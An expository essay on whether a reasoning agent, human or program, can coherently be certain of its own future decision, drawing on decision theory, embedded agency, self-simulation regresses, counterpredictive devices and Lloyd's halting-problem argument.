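# Whether a reasoning agent can coherently be certain of its own future decision

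## What would it mean to be certain of one's own future decision?

A self-prediction is a belief about what one will choose. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether a person can hold such a belief while still deciding, and researchers who study programs that reason about their own code have run into much the same question. It arises even in a very simple choice. An agent that wants only money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, but not both. If someone asks which bill it will take, it seems able to answer at once that it will take the $10 bill.

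Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, also call taking the ten obvious, but then describe how an agent that knows its own behaviour can have trouble reaching that choice. Even before that trouble starts, it is unclear whether the agent's answer is a forecast or a decision made too quickly for anyone to notice. The agent knows the two amounts and that it prefers more money to less, but to conclude "I will take the ten" it has to compare ten with five, and it would make its choice by that same comparison.

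Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes prediction from decision by the question each answers. Someone who predicts losing a match has asked whether they will lose and looked at evidence, such as the opponent's strength, while someone who decides to throw the match has asked whether to lose and looked at what they would gain by it. Both conclude that they will lose. Prediction and decision are hard to separate in the case of the bills, because the facts that make taking the ten likely are also the reasons to take it, and an agent that tries to predict its choice from those facts is liable to end up making the choice. They are easier to separate when the prediction comes from testimony. An observer who has watched the agent take the larger bill forty times in a row could tell it what it is about to do, and if the agent believed the observer, it would have a prediction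 but would not yet have made a decision.

### Knowing the procedure without knowing the output

An agent here is anything, whether a person or a program, that chooses among options by reasoning. Its decision procedure is the process that takes its situation as input and yields its choice. For the bills, this could be the single rule "take the larger amount." The agent's options are the acts it regards as open to it in a given choice. Deliberation is the reasoning between facing the choice and settling it, which may take a millisecond for the bills and months for a job offer.

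A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1, that should follow the rules of probability. Having a credence is weaker than predicting in the everyday sense. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek gives each of a million lottery tickets a one-in-a-million credence of winning, without predicting that any particular ticket will win. "Self-prediction" here covers both the outright belief that one will take the ten and a credence of, say, 0.8 that one will.

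An agent can be uncertain about its own choice for two reasons. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running an algorithm that an onlooker knows. The onlooker may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss that nobody saw. Or the onlooker may know the input but not have worked out what the algorithm does with it, for example if it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. Thinking harder can resolve only the second kind of uncertainty, which is called logical uncertainty because it is about what follows from facts one already has.

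An agent can know its own decision procedure and still not know what it will decide. Suppose the two bills are now in envelopes. Envelope A holds $10 if the 87,653rd digit of pi is even and $5 if it is odd, and envelope B holds the other bill. The decision procedure is still one line long, and the agent knows both the procedure and everything relevant about its situation. But until it works out the digit, it has no better than an even chance of guessing which envelope it will take. The agent facing the open bills could predict its choice because the computation was short, not because it had special insight into itself.

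### Credence 1 and absolute certainty

The philosopher Isaac Levi, the best-known defender of the view that deliberating excludes predicting one's choice, insisted on distinguishing certainty from probability 1, which most discussions fail to do. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) uses the example of a fair coin tossed forever. With probability 1, the share of heads settles at one half, but it might not, because the coin could come up heads every time. The probability that the first *n* tosses are all heads is (1/2)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows, so an endless run of heads has probability 0. The same is true of every other exact sequence, and one of them has to occur. An event can therefore have probability 0 and remain what Levi calls a serious possibility.

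Levi calls the attitude that fits the coin "almost" certainty. Absolute certainty is stronger, because it is full belief and rules out the alternative as a serious possibility. Someone who is absolutely certain of something has credence 1 in it, but the reverse does not hold.

With two bills on a table and no infinite sequences in sight this may look like hair-splitting, and in practice an agent with credence 1 in the ten will usually have dismissed the five altogether. The distinction still matters for what an argument can prove. An argument that credence 1 is never justified counts against absolute certainty too, since absolute certainty carries credence 1 with it. An argument that an agent must treat each of its options as a serious possibility while it weighs them leaves credence 1 untouched. (Everyday certainty is often neither. "I'm certain I'll take the ten" can mean something like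 0.999, and nobody saying it has done the sum.)

It also matters what the certainty is about. Levi grants that a deliberating agent may be absolutely certain that it will take exactly one of its options, without being certain which one. Hájek similarly distinguishes being certain that one will choose rationally from being certain what one will rationally choose. For example, the agent with the envelopes could be quite sure of taking the fuller envelope and still think itself equally likely to take A or B.

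### When someone asks

The answer may also depend on when the agent predicts its decision. In Hájek's example, a diner will have red or white wine tonight. In the morning, the diner is only wondering idly about the choice and has not begun to deliberate. A forecast at that point seems no different from a forecast of anything else. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, quotes even Levi as allowing an agent to take the same predictive attitude to its own later choices as to other people's.

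Once a diner has the wine list and starts to deliberate, Levi denies that a useful self-prediction can survive, while Hájek sees no reason why it should not. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, illustrate why the timing might matter. The owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest each morning whether they will have toast, and whether they expect to order toast tomorrow. The first answer is an order, which goes on the bill. The second is only a guess, and the guest keeps guessing wrong. After a week, the owner sarcastically asks whether the guest will have toast and whether the guest expects to order toast today. It is hard to see how the guest could answer the second question without simply answering the first.

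Once the diner settles on red, there is a decision to be certain about, and the basis for certainty is now that the diner has chosen. But the diner may still not act on that decision. Hieronymi describes a walker who has arranged to go out at 7:30 every morning but loses the resolve to go between waking and 7:30, with warm coffee to hand and dreary weather outside. Similarly, a program's stored choice can change before anything carries it out. At the moment of acting, almost no time remains for such a change, so there is very little left to be wrong about.

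Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, which Hájek summarises, is one account of how an agent's credences change as it decides. The agent starts undecided, with some credence in each option. It works out how good each option looks, shifts credence towards those that look better than its present state of indecision, and repeats. Its credence in the act it ends up choosing becomes "virtually 1" at the moment of decision. In this model, there is no sharp line between predicting and deciding, and the agent is close to certain only once deliberation ends.

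### What "incoherent" can mean

The claim that it is incoherent to be certain of one's own choice can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

In the narrowest sense, an agent's beliefs are incoherent if they break the rules of probability. Rabinowicz explains these rules through betting. If an agent regards 90 as a fair price for a bet that pays 200 if it takes the ten, its betting rate for taking the ten is 90/200, or 0.45. Its betting rates are coherent if no set of bets it regards as fair would guarantee a loss. An agent with a rate of 0.7 for taking the ten and 0.7 for taking the five would pay $1.40 for two bets that each pay $1, only one of which can win, and so would lose 40 cents whichever it took. Rates of 1 for the ten and 0 for the five don't guarantee a loss, so the rules of probability allow an agent to be certain of its choice.

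The rules of probability can require an agent to be certain of its own decision. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. That fact follows from any truth of arithmetic, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is even as that 1 + 1 = 2. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) concludes that a fully coherent set of probabilities gives probability 1 to the output of every computation that finishes. So if an agent knows its own procedure and input, and the procedure is a program that halts, full coherence requires the agent to be certain of its choice before it has computed it. Such an agent would be incoherent if it thought it was equally likely to choose either of two envelopes.

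Few people would call that agent irrational, and *Inductive Coherence* takes the result as a reason to work with approximations to full coherence. Hájek quotes Robert Stalnaker's related point that a reasoner who already knew every consequence of its beliefs would not need to deliberate. Whether an agent can be certain of its decision before making it is therefore an interesting question only for agents that take time to reason.

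A belief can satisfy all these rules and still turn out false because someone holds it. A dieter who is certain of refusing cake sees no harm in keeping one in the house, and then eats it. Similarly, an agent that checks its own forecast and does the opposite will take the five if it gives credence 1 to taking the ten, even though no set of bets at its betting rates would guarantee it a loss. Beliefs can also help make themselves true, as when confidence in keeping a resolution helps someone keep it. To judge such a belief, one must check whether it is still correct given its own influence on the outcome.

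The remaining objection is that certainty makes deliberation pointless. This is close to Levi's own complaint, which people often mistake for a stronger one. Levi says outright that an agent can have probabilities for its own options without contradiction, but he thinks these probabilities play no part in deliberation and calls them a "useless epiphenomenon". Hieronymi thinks the worry about pointlessness confuses an outcome's being certain with its being unaffected by one's choice. A patient may have a 30% chance of developing a terminal illness that no decision of theirs can affect. Deciding whether to have the illness would be pointless even though the outcome is uncertain. Taking the ten, by contrast, is certain but depends entirely on the agent's choosing it. The medical case shows that a lack of control is enough to make deciding pointless. To show that certainty is never enough, Hieronymi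 needs further cases in which someone is sure of a decision before making it.

### Right once and right every time

Suppose an agent says with complete conviction that it will take the ten, and then takes it. Its prediction was correct, but that doesn't show that it knew what it would do. A certain prediction can be correct by accident, as a stopped clock shows the right time twice a day.

A method of predicting one's own decisions gives reliable certainty if the certainty it produces is never wrong over the range of decisions to which the agent applies it. Reliability therefore depends on that range. The prediction "I will take whichever bill has the larger number on it" may never fail an agent that only ever meets bills in plain view. With the envelopes, it doesn't identify a choice until somebody computes the digit. For the contrary agent, which acts against its own forecasts, it is wrong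 every time the agent relies on it. A method that gives certainty only about easy choices and no answer about the rest might never be wrong, but this is a much more modest kind of reliability than that of a method that must always give an answer.

*Logical Induction* lists calibration among the marks of a good reasoner: of the things it expects with probability 0.3, about three in ten should happen. At probability 1, this standard allows no errors. An agent that correctly predicted ten thousand of its own decisions and then got the next one wrong would have an excellent record, but not one of reliable certainty. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that if an agent is free to choose between its options, it will not always be possible to predict what it will do, even with full information about the agent and its situation and with no randomness in how it decides.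 Because the claim is only that prediction is not always possible, a proof that every method fails in some case would be compatible with any number of correct and confident predictions.

Three claims of quite different strength remain to be tested. The weakest is that an agent is normally uncertain of its output before computing it. The envelopes make this plausible, but the claim must allow exceptions for computations as short as the one about the bills, and for agents that learn what they will do from someone else.

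A second claim is that literal certainty should be rare. *Logical Induction* includes a version of this claim among its requirements: a good reasoner should not hold extreme beliefs about mathematical facts without a basis in proof. It is less clear whether the same caution should apply to beliefs about one's own choices, since a choice is partly a fact about a computation and partly an event in the world, where an agent can lose its resolve or fail to carry out the action it intended.

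The boldest claim is that no self-prediction can be reliably certain. As stated, this seems too strong, because the agent that only ever faces bills in plain view, and predicts nothing else, could be reliably certain of its decisions. The claim is worth taking seriously when it concerns a method that must predict every decision the agent could face, including decisions that depend on the prediction itself.

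## Why can an agent not just run its decision procedure to learn the result?

The most direct way for a program to predict its own choice is to run a copy of its own code. A deterministic program always returns the same output for the same input, so a faithful copy given the same input must return whatever the original will choose. If this worked, the agent with the $5 and $10 bills could be certain of its decision before making it, barring a hardware fault.

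Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, lets a programmer write a program that has access to its own text, so getting the code isn't the difficulty. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* points out that no finite system can contain itself as a proper part, but it can contain a description of itself and simulate itself from that. Getting such a description is harder for people than for programs. The same paper, drawing on John von Neumann, holds that something outside the system has to supply the description, because in general the system can't obtain it by inspecting itself.

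### A copy that starts by running a copy

Suppose the agent's procedure is to run a copy of the whole procedure on the present input, then use the copy's result to compare the bills and choose. Since the copy is faithful, it also begins by running a copy, which begins by running another. None of them ever reaches the comparison, so none returns a result, and the agent never takes a bill. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) describes the same regress on a larger scale. A computer that exactly simulates the universe it sits in must also simulate itself running the simulation, and so on without end. The paper concludes from this that such a simulation is impossible.

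Endless nesting is possible in some settings. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) uses the idea behind Kleene's theorem to construct a set of tiles that simulates itself, with large blocks of tiles behaving like single tiles from the same set. The nesting can continue forever because an infinite plane has room for blocks of every size, but an agent that must eventually pick up a bill has only finitely many steps.

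If an agent's whole decision procedure takes T steps, a complete copy run on the same input also takes T steps. To run that copy as part of the procedure, the agent needs at least one more step to start it or read its result. T would then have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible for a finite number. Raising the agent's step limit doesn't help, because the argument holds for any limit. In practice, the agent runs out of steps quickly, since simulating one step of a program usually takes more than one step. If it takes ten, an agent limited to 1,000,000 steps can run at most 100,000 steps of the first copy, 10,000 of the copy inside it, and one of the sixth copy.

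A programmer could stop the regress by giving each copy a smaller budget of steps and a default answer for when the budget is too small to run another copy. Say the default is "take the bill on the left," the bill on the left is the five, and each layer returns whatever answer it gets from the layer below. The innermost copy then returns "five," each layer above returns the same answer, and the agent takes the five. The agent has predicted its choice correctly, but neither it nor any of the copies has compared the two amounts. The first copy also doesn't exactly reproduce the agent's run, because the budget is part of the input, and a budget of 100,000 steps is a different input from a budget of 1,000,000.

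The programmer could instead remove the self-simulation and let the agent run a shortened copy that only compares the bills. This copy returns "ten" almost at once, but it is a different program from the agent, so how well its output predicts the agent's decision depends on what the agent does next. If the agent always takes whatever the copy returns, the prediction can't fail, but running the copy is then how the agent deliberates, so it doesn't learn its decision before deliberating. If the agent reasons further, the output is only evidence about how that reasoning will end.

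The quality of the evidence depends on what the copy leaves out. With a job offer, a copy that considers only the salary and the commute might be right most of the time. With the two envelopes, a copy that stops before computing the digit of pi does no better than a coin toss.

People seem to manage with a simplified model of themselves. Davidmanheim, a commenter on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), makes this point and adds that we are very good at using such models when we bother. In the commenter's example, it is 10 p.m. and a person has a five-page report due at 10 the next morning. They know they will think less clearly at 1 a.m., so they plan now to work a little, sleep at 12:30 and get up at 5:30. They can make this plan without simulating a night's thinking, though the same model would be very bad at predicting the report's third paragraph.

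### When the run finishes

Now suppose the procedure contains no self-simulation and the agent runs it to the end. After 700,000 steps, it returns "ten." The agent can then be certain of the answer, but it has also made its decision. "Ten" would be a forecast only if the agent still had something left to decide, and in that case it would not have run its whole procedure.

In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody can write a decision algorithm that saves effort by directly outputting the only action it can output. The algorithm has to suppose that it takes each of several actions, work out what would follow, and compare the results, and it can't know which action it will actually take until it has finished. Seth Lloyd's *A Turing test for free will* (2013) argues that simulating a decision is strictly harder than making it. *Free agency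 and determinism* (2021) quotes Lloyd's conclusion that a decider can't know its decision beforehand "without effectively simulating the entire decision-making process." Lloyd's proof is related to the diagonal arguments against infallible self-prediction, and it concerns methods that have to work for every decider.

### Why "run your source code" is no answer

Even if an agent has unlimited time, telling it to run its own code doesn't answer the question of what it should do. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, makes this point at the start of *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a 2009 post on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this work first appeared. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. It has its own source code S and a string X of all its memories and sensory data, and it has to choose an output string Y. Dai says "Run S" can't be the answer because the question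 is what S should be.

Suppose S's only instruction were to return whatever S returns. The corresponding equation, S(X) = S(X), is true whether the output is "five" or "ten." Running S would produce the same regress as before, because S would keep calling itself. So S must rank the possible outputs by something other than which one it will produce.

Dai therefore asks what would follow if S, given X, returned Y rather than some other output. Any program that calls S with input X would receive Y. A program that calls a different subroutine would also be affected if that subroutine always gives the same output as S. For the bills, the world can be a short program that calls S and pays the amount of whichever bill S names. S calculates that "five" leads to $5 and "ten" leads to $10, and it returns "ten."

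In the general version, S considers every way E that the programs it cares about might run. For each possible output Y, it gives each E a probability P_Y(E), and it returns the Y for which the following sum is largest:

Σ P_Y(E) · U(E)

Here U(E) measures how much S values E. Dai leaves the calculation of the probabilities to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine" because how to handle uncertainty about mathematics was an open problem. The formula doesn't use the probability that S will return Y, so S can rank "five" against "ten" and decide between them without predicting its choice.

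### What "could" means for a deterministic agent

If S is deterministic, it will return exactly one output, so it isn't obvious what it means to ask what "would happen" if it returned the other. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, uses this puzzle to show how hard it is to define a good decision. Yudkowsky and two other LessWrong contributors, Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov, have each defended a version of the reply that a deterministic agent has several options open to it because it has not yet worked out which one it will take.

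Yudkowsky begins with simple planning programs, which take a starting state, a goal and some actions, and build up a set of states they can reach. Someone who can drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, can mark Berkeley as reachable without making the trip. The planner has to mark its own basic actions as reachable at the start, or it would have nothing to search through. On this account, "I could take the five" means that taking it is one of those actions, and that I would get it if I wanted to. This can be true even if it is physically impossible that I will want to.

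Slepnev's 2010 post *What a reduction of "could" could look like* turns the idea into an algorithm. The world and the agent are both fixed programs, and the agent has the source code of both. It searches, up to some maximum length, for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent returns A, the world returns U." It then returns the A paired with the largest U. With the bills, it would prove that returning "five" yields 5 and that returning "ten" yields 10. It can prove both from the world's code, so it doesn't have to run itself. (Misleading proofs about the act not taken are a separate problem.) The agent will return only one of the answers, so one of the two statements has a false condition, but the agent hasn't found out which. It still has options despite having a complete description of itself, because it hasn't derived everything that follows from that description.

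But ignorance alone isn't enough to give an agent options. The agent with the envelopes doesn't know whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, but it can't choose the digit. *Controlling Constant Programs*, which Nesov posted a month after Slepnev's post, explains the difference. An agent can only try to infer most mathematical facts. It usually can't infer facts about its own decision, but it can settle them any way it likes by deciding. Its deliberation therefore settles which envelope it takes but has no effect on pi.

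The second condition also rules out a familiar excuse. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"* includes Chris Leong's example of a student who has a test on Friday and is choosing between studying and going to the beach. The student reasons that the universe is deterministic, so the result already exists and there is no point in studying. But the student's choice helps produce the result, whatever it is, so a student who goes to the beach because of this argument hasn't discovered a result that would have happened anyway.

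### A report that you will take the five

An agent might still get an early report of its own decision, and it is unclear what it should do with one. Nesov and a commenter called Shmi argued about this in the 2018 comments on Demski and Garrabrant's post. Shmi proposed that an agent facing the bills should examine its own algorithm and see that it takes the ten. In Shmi's view, the agent needn't ask what would happen if it took the five, because an agent that took the five would be a different agent.

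Nesov asked what happens if an agent examines its decision procedure and gets the result "you take $5." To use the result, the agent needs a response ready for every possible result. Only one can occur in the real run. The others belong to hypothetical cases that turn out to be impossible, but an agent reasoning inside one of those cases couldn't tell. So an agent that gets the result "you take $5" shouldn't assume that its decision is settled. It may be in a hypothetical case, and responding by taking the $10 would make that case impossible. The title of a 2017 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, sums up this view.

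The idea that an agent could reason inside a case that never happens is easier to accept when somebody else is modelling the agent. A predictor who wants to know how the agent would respond to "five" can feed "five" to a copy of it, and the copy will reason just as the original would. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* makes a similar point about people. If a predictor forecasts your choice by simulating your brain, and if running the right process is enough for consciousness, you can't know that you aren't the simulation. Nesov's claim goes further, since a hypothetical case need not run on any machine.

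Shmi was not persuaded, arguing that an accurate examination of an algorithm has to agree with what the algorithm does when it runs. If the agent takes the ten, an examination that returns "five" is wrong, and the agent needs a better analyser. The same would be true if the agent were examining somebody else's algorithm. When Nesov said that nothing stops the agent from taking the other bill, Shmi took this to mean that an agent could act against its own programming.

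To test the two positions, split the agent into an analyser, which produces a report of what the agent will do, and a rule for responding to the report. Nesov calls the rule a map from predictions to decisions and says it could be anything. With two bills there are four possible rules:

| Response to "five" | Response to "ten" | Which report would be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Take the five | Take the ten | Either |
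| Take the ten | Take the ten | Only "ten" |
| Take the five | Take the five | Only "five" |
| Take the ten | Take the five | Neither |

Shmi is right that no agent in this table receives an accurate report of "five" and then takes the ten. But an agent that only looks up what it does is following the first rule. If its analyser reports "five," it takes the five, so the report is accurate and a better analyser wouldn't help. An accurate analyser never reports "five" to an agent with the second rule, because the report would be false. That agent never carries out its response to "five" in the real run, but only that response distinguishes it from the agent that can end up taking the five.

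The table also shows how analysing one's own algorithm differs from analysing a stranger's. Someone analysing a stranger's program, which will never see the analysis, can just write down the result. If the program reads the result before choosing, as it does when an agent analyses itself, the report must still be accurate after the program has read it, and for the last rule no such report exists. So Nesov's side of the argument is stronger, although "nothing stops you" is an unhelpful way to put it. The agent can't depart from its code, but the code includes its response to the report, and that response can be to choose something other than what the report predicts.

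The report still doesn't help an agent choose a bill. An agent with the second rule takes the ten regardless of the report, so it could have skipped the analysis and just compared the two amounts.

### When an agent can learn its output early

An agent that has faced exactly the same case before can learn what it will choose by looking up what it did, without repeating the whole deliberation. But in Dai's framing the input X includes all of the agent's memories, so an agent that remembers its earlier choice no longer has the same input. The lookup is still reliable if somebody wipes the program's memory between runs and keeps the log elsewhere, or if the program's code returns the logged answer whenever it finds one. A diner who remembers choosing red wine last week has good but not conclusive evidence about what they will choose tonight.

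Running a copy on faster hardware also gets around the step budget, because the budget limits steps, not seconds. An identical program on a machine a thousand times as fast will finish first. Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) stresses that arguments from computing time can't prevent one agent, Alice, from predicting another, Bob. The theorem behind such arguments only rules out simulating a program of n² steps in significantly fewer than n² steps, so Alice can take as many steps as Bob and still predict him if she finishes first.

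Aaronson adds that Alice must not tell Bob her prediction before it comes true. Hearing it would give Bob an input that her copy of him lacked. Alice could test each possible prediction on the copy and tell Bob one that the copy fulfills, but no such prediction exists if Bob does the opposite of whatever he hears.

Finally, an agent can sometimes prove what a program will do without running it. Suppose a program computes the 87,653rd digit of pi, discards it, and takes the larger of two bills in plain view. Anyone who reads the code can see that the digit doesn't affect the choice, and so can know the output long before the program produces it. A reply to *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"* notes that no single method can prove what every algorithm will do, but that such proofs are possible for many particular algorithms, possibly including the one that is running you.

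A proof can save time over running the program by skipping parts of the computation. Dai, commenting on Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), points out that a proof by simulation has a length proportional to the program's running time, so it gives the agent no head start. Nesov doesn't think a head start would be desirable, because the decision methods he studies fail if the agent can infer its own choice too soon. The output of a program that halts follows from its code, so a proof of the agent's decision always exists. Nesov writes that a designer can at best hope the agent won't find this proof before deciding. One safeguard, the "chicken rule," has the agent act against any such proof it finds.

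## Could a predictor inside the agent always be right about it?

A very simple machine can prove wrong any forecast of its behaviour that it reads. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes a box with a green light and a red light. The box reads a forecast of which light it will flash, then flashes the other one. It needs no free will or randomness, only a simple program that outputs 1 when it reads 0 and 0 when it reads 1.

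An agent could also obey forecasts. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, call this a fatalist mechanism. The table compares the two kinds of agent.

| Forecast the agent reads | What a defiant agent does | What an obedient agent does |
|---|---|---|
| "Green" | Flashes red, so the forecast is wrong | Flashes green, so the forecast is right |
| "Red" | Flashes green, so the forecast is wrong | Flashes red, so the forecast is right |

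Only the defiant agent makes every forecast it reads false. Rummens and Cuypers express the difference as an equation. Let P be the forecast and A the act. If the agent chooses by reading the forecast, then A = f(P), where f describes how it responds. The forecast is correct only if P = A, so P must satisfy P = f(P). Every P satisfies this equation for the obedient agent, but for the defiant agent it becomes P = not-P, which has no solution.

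They expect that such equations will usually have no solution, but in small cases most do. Three of the four possible rules for responding to a report about the two bills allow an accurate report, and with three options, 19 of the 27 possible rules do. These counts don't show how often each response occurs in real life, but they do show that letting an agent read a forecast is not in general enough to make the forecast wrong.

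Neither extra knowledge nor extra time helps the predictor against the defiant box. Suppose the predictor prints "green" by default whenever it finds no solution. Everyone, including the predictor, then knows that the box will flash red, but the predictor can't print "red" because the box would respond by flashing green. A bystander, however, can see what the predictor printed and name the other light. If the box reads forecasts from two people, one saying "green" and the other "red," one of them will be right whichever light it flashes. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, notes that an agent can falsify at most one fewer predictors than it has options.

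So the predictor can hold a true belief about the box, provided the box reads only what the predictor prints. This way out disappears if the predictor is part of the agent and the agent responds to its own beliefs. The contrary agent, which acts against its own forecasts, can't keep the correct answer to itself, because holding the belief is what triggers the opposite choice. (A credence between 0 and 1 can survive some kinds of defiance, but a firm forecast can't survive this one.)

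### From Popper to Scriven

Karl Popper's 1950 articles on indeterminism in physics were an early attempt to show that a predictor can't forecast its own future even in a deterministic world. As Rummens and Cuypers describe them, two of his three arguments concern information: a physical predictor can't fully describe its own activity of describing, and it can't contain enough information about itself. The other argument uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor refute. Popper asks whether a computer could predict if it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it has at that later time. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a designer could make the computer print an error message whenever it meets such a question, which would make its behaviour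 easy to predict. The reply works because Popper's example involves a question that the machine may be unable to answer, rather than a choice that depends on the forecast.

Donald MacKay, who studied the brain as an information system, connected the forecast to the choice. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he imagines a super-scientist who can see everything in your brain and writes a description of it. If it describes your metabolism, you can read it and believe it, and nothing changes. If it describes your breathing, the excitement of reading it may change how fast you breathe, but a scientist who intends to show it to you can allow for this and find a description that will be correct once you have read it. MacKay thinks no such adjustment is possible for the part of your brain that takes in the description, because your brain would already have to be in the state that reading it produces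 for the description to be right in advance.

MacKay concludes that the description is valid for the scientist, as long as the scientist keeps it private, but it isn't "the truth," because you would be wrong to believe it. For you, the matter is "logically indeterminate." MacKay's *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970) contrasts this with astronomy, where everyone who accepts the theory and the data must accept the same dates for future eclipses.

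MacKay's argument has two problems. Rummens and Cuypers object to its notion of truth, under which a forecast that comes true in every detail doesn't count as true if telling the agent would have made it false. The argument also draws conclusions about choices too quickly from claims about brain states. Reading the paper makes a description of your earlier brain state out of date, but the forecast "you will take the ten" can still be correct, since you may read it, undergo whatever brain changes reading involves, and take the ten anyway. For someone who simply wants more money, the choice of bill is more like the breathing rate than MacKay allows.

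Scriven showed that a chooser can make a forecast false without being told what it is. In his argument, a predictor has information about a chooser who would rather prove the predictor wrong than get any particular option. The chooser knows what information the predictor has and can work out what it implies before the choice is due. If it implied that the chooser would take a certain option, the chooser would work this out and take another, so the forecast would be false. The information therefore implies either a false forecast or no forecast.

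The proof assumes that the chooser can finish the calculation in time. Rummens and Cuypers recount that several critics thought the whole question was whether the predictor or the chooser calculates faster. Using the theory of computation, we can say exactly how much speed matters.

### The halting argument

In *A Turing test for free will*, Seth Lloyd treats a decider as a program that receives a problem and answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, or runs forever without answering. Programs and problems are both finite pieces of text, so we can number them all, and d(k) is the answer that decider d gives to problem k. If a method f were always right about every decider, then given d and k, it would always finish and return 1, 0, or F for "fails to answer."

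Given f, a programmer can write a new decider, c. When c receives problem k, it runs f(k,k) to find out what decider k does with problem k. It then answers 0 if f returns 1, and 1 if f returns 0 or F.

Since c is a program, it has a number, and the programmer can give it the problem with that number. c then runs f(c,c), which is supposed to forecast c's answer. If the forecast is 1, c answers 0. If the forecast is 0, or F, which means that c will never answer, c answers 1. The forecast is wrong in every case, so no such f can exist.

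This is a diagonal argument, named for the diagonal of a table with a row for each decider and a column for each problem. The new decider reverses the entries on that diagonal (decider 1 on problem 1, decider 2 on problem 2, and so on), so it differs from every row in at least one place. Alan Turing used the same construction in 1936 to prove that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. This is the halting problem, and Lloyd extends it from whether a program stops to what it answers.

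Ismael finds Lloyd's use of the halting argument "rather peculiar." In her view, limits on computation have nothing to do with why agents can't know their decisions in advance, because an agent that could simulate its decision with little computation could still use the result to do something else. She is right, but this is a weak objection to the halting argument, which also depends on defiance. Decider c defies the forecast as the box with two lights does, but computes the forecast itself, as Scriven's chooser does.

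It is less clear whether the argument applies to an agent that wants to predict only itself. The method f has to cover every decider, which is a whole table, while the agent needs only its own row. That row may be very easy to predict, as it is for an agent that always takes the larger of two bills in plain view. But if an agent can follow any instructions that a computer can follow, its row contains the behaviour of every other decider, because somebody can instruct it to act like any of them.

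Suppose such an agent finds a note beside the $5 and $10 bills: "Run your forecaster on this choice, then take the bill it doesn't name." If the agent follows the note, its forecaster can't correctly name the bill the agent will take. The forecaster may name the wrong bill, give no forecast, or never finish, as when an agent simulates itself simulating itself, and so on. This supports Lloyd's conclusion that a computationally universal decider, one able to simulate any program, can't answer every question about its own future behaviour.

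### The argument with a deadline

The halting argument allows deciders unlimited time, which no real decider has. Lloyd gives the example of a dog deciding whether to flee. If it hasn't fled by a certain point, it has to fight. When not answering by a deadline counts as a "no," anyone can find out what a decider does by running it until the deadline. The remaining question is whether a general method could find out sooner.

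Let |d| and |k| be the lengths of d and k in bits, and let T be a function that sets the deadline. A decider d working on problem k gets T(|d| + |k|) steps. Define f(d,k) as d's answer if it arrives within the deadline, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that some program can compute f(d,k) within the same deadline. Lloyd then defines a new decider:

g(k) = NOT f(k,k)

So g outputs the opposite of what f gives, either 0 or 1. Lloyd reasons that if f meets the deadline, g does too. When g is given its own number as the problem, it therefore answers in time, and f must report that answer correctly, so f(g,g) = g(g). But by definition, g(g) = NOT f(g,g). This is a contradiction, so no program can compute f within the deadline.

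g takes slightly longer than f, because it also has to copy its input and reverse f's answer. Suppose the deadline is 1,000,000 steps and this extra work takes 100. If f takes 999,900 steps or fewer, g finishes in time and the contradiction follows. If f takes the full 1,000,000, g finishes 100 steps late. Having no answer from g at the deadline counts as 0, so f can correctly report 0 and there is no contradiction. On a Turing machine, the idealised computer in Lloyd's proof, a programmer can make up for the extra steps by packing more work into each step. For a given physical machine, it is safer to say that no general method can finish before the deadline by more than a small margin.

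A general method needs more steps than the deadline allows, but how many more is a separate question. Lloyd's proof adapts a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, and he notes that they show g can be computed in on the order of T² steps. With a deadline of 1,000,000 steps, that would be a trillion. This is a loose upper limit. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* gives a much smaller overhead, stating that a program that takes n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n². For n = 1,000, the increase is from 1,000,000 steps to about 1,000,700, leaving out constant factors, which in practice add far more steps.

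Lloyd describes prediction as "strictly harder" than deciding, and the theorem supports this for methods that must work on every decider. It doesn't support his further claim that anyone who predicts our decisions must, on average, put in at least as much effort as we do, because the proof shows only that each method has at least one hard case.

### What the theorem leaves open

For every general method of prediction, there is some decision that it gets wrong, doesn't answer, or answers too late. The theorem doesn't show that any single decision is unpredictable by every method. For any yes-or-no decision that somebody will in fact make, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is right, though neither program is useful as a general method.

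Scriven makes the same point by comparison with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. However much one strengthens a system of the relevant kind, there will be some formula that the stronger system can't prove, but the theorem doesn't produce a formula that no system can prove. Similarly, learning more about a chooser makes some new predictions possible, while others remain impossible.

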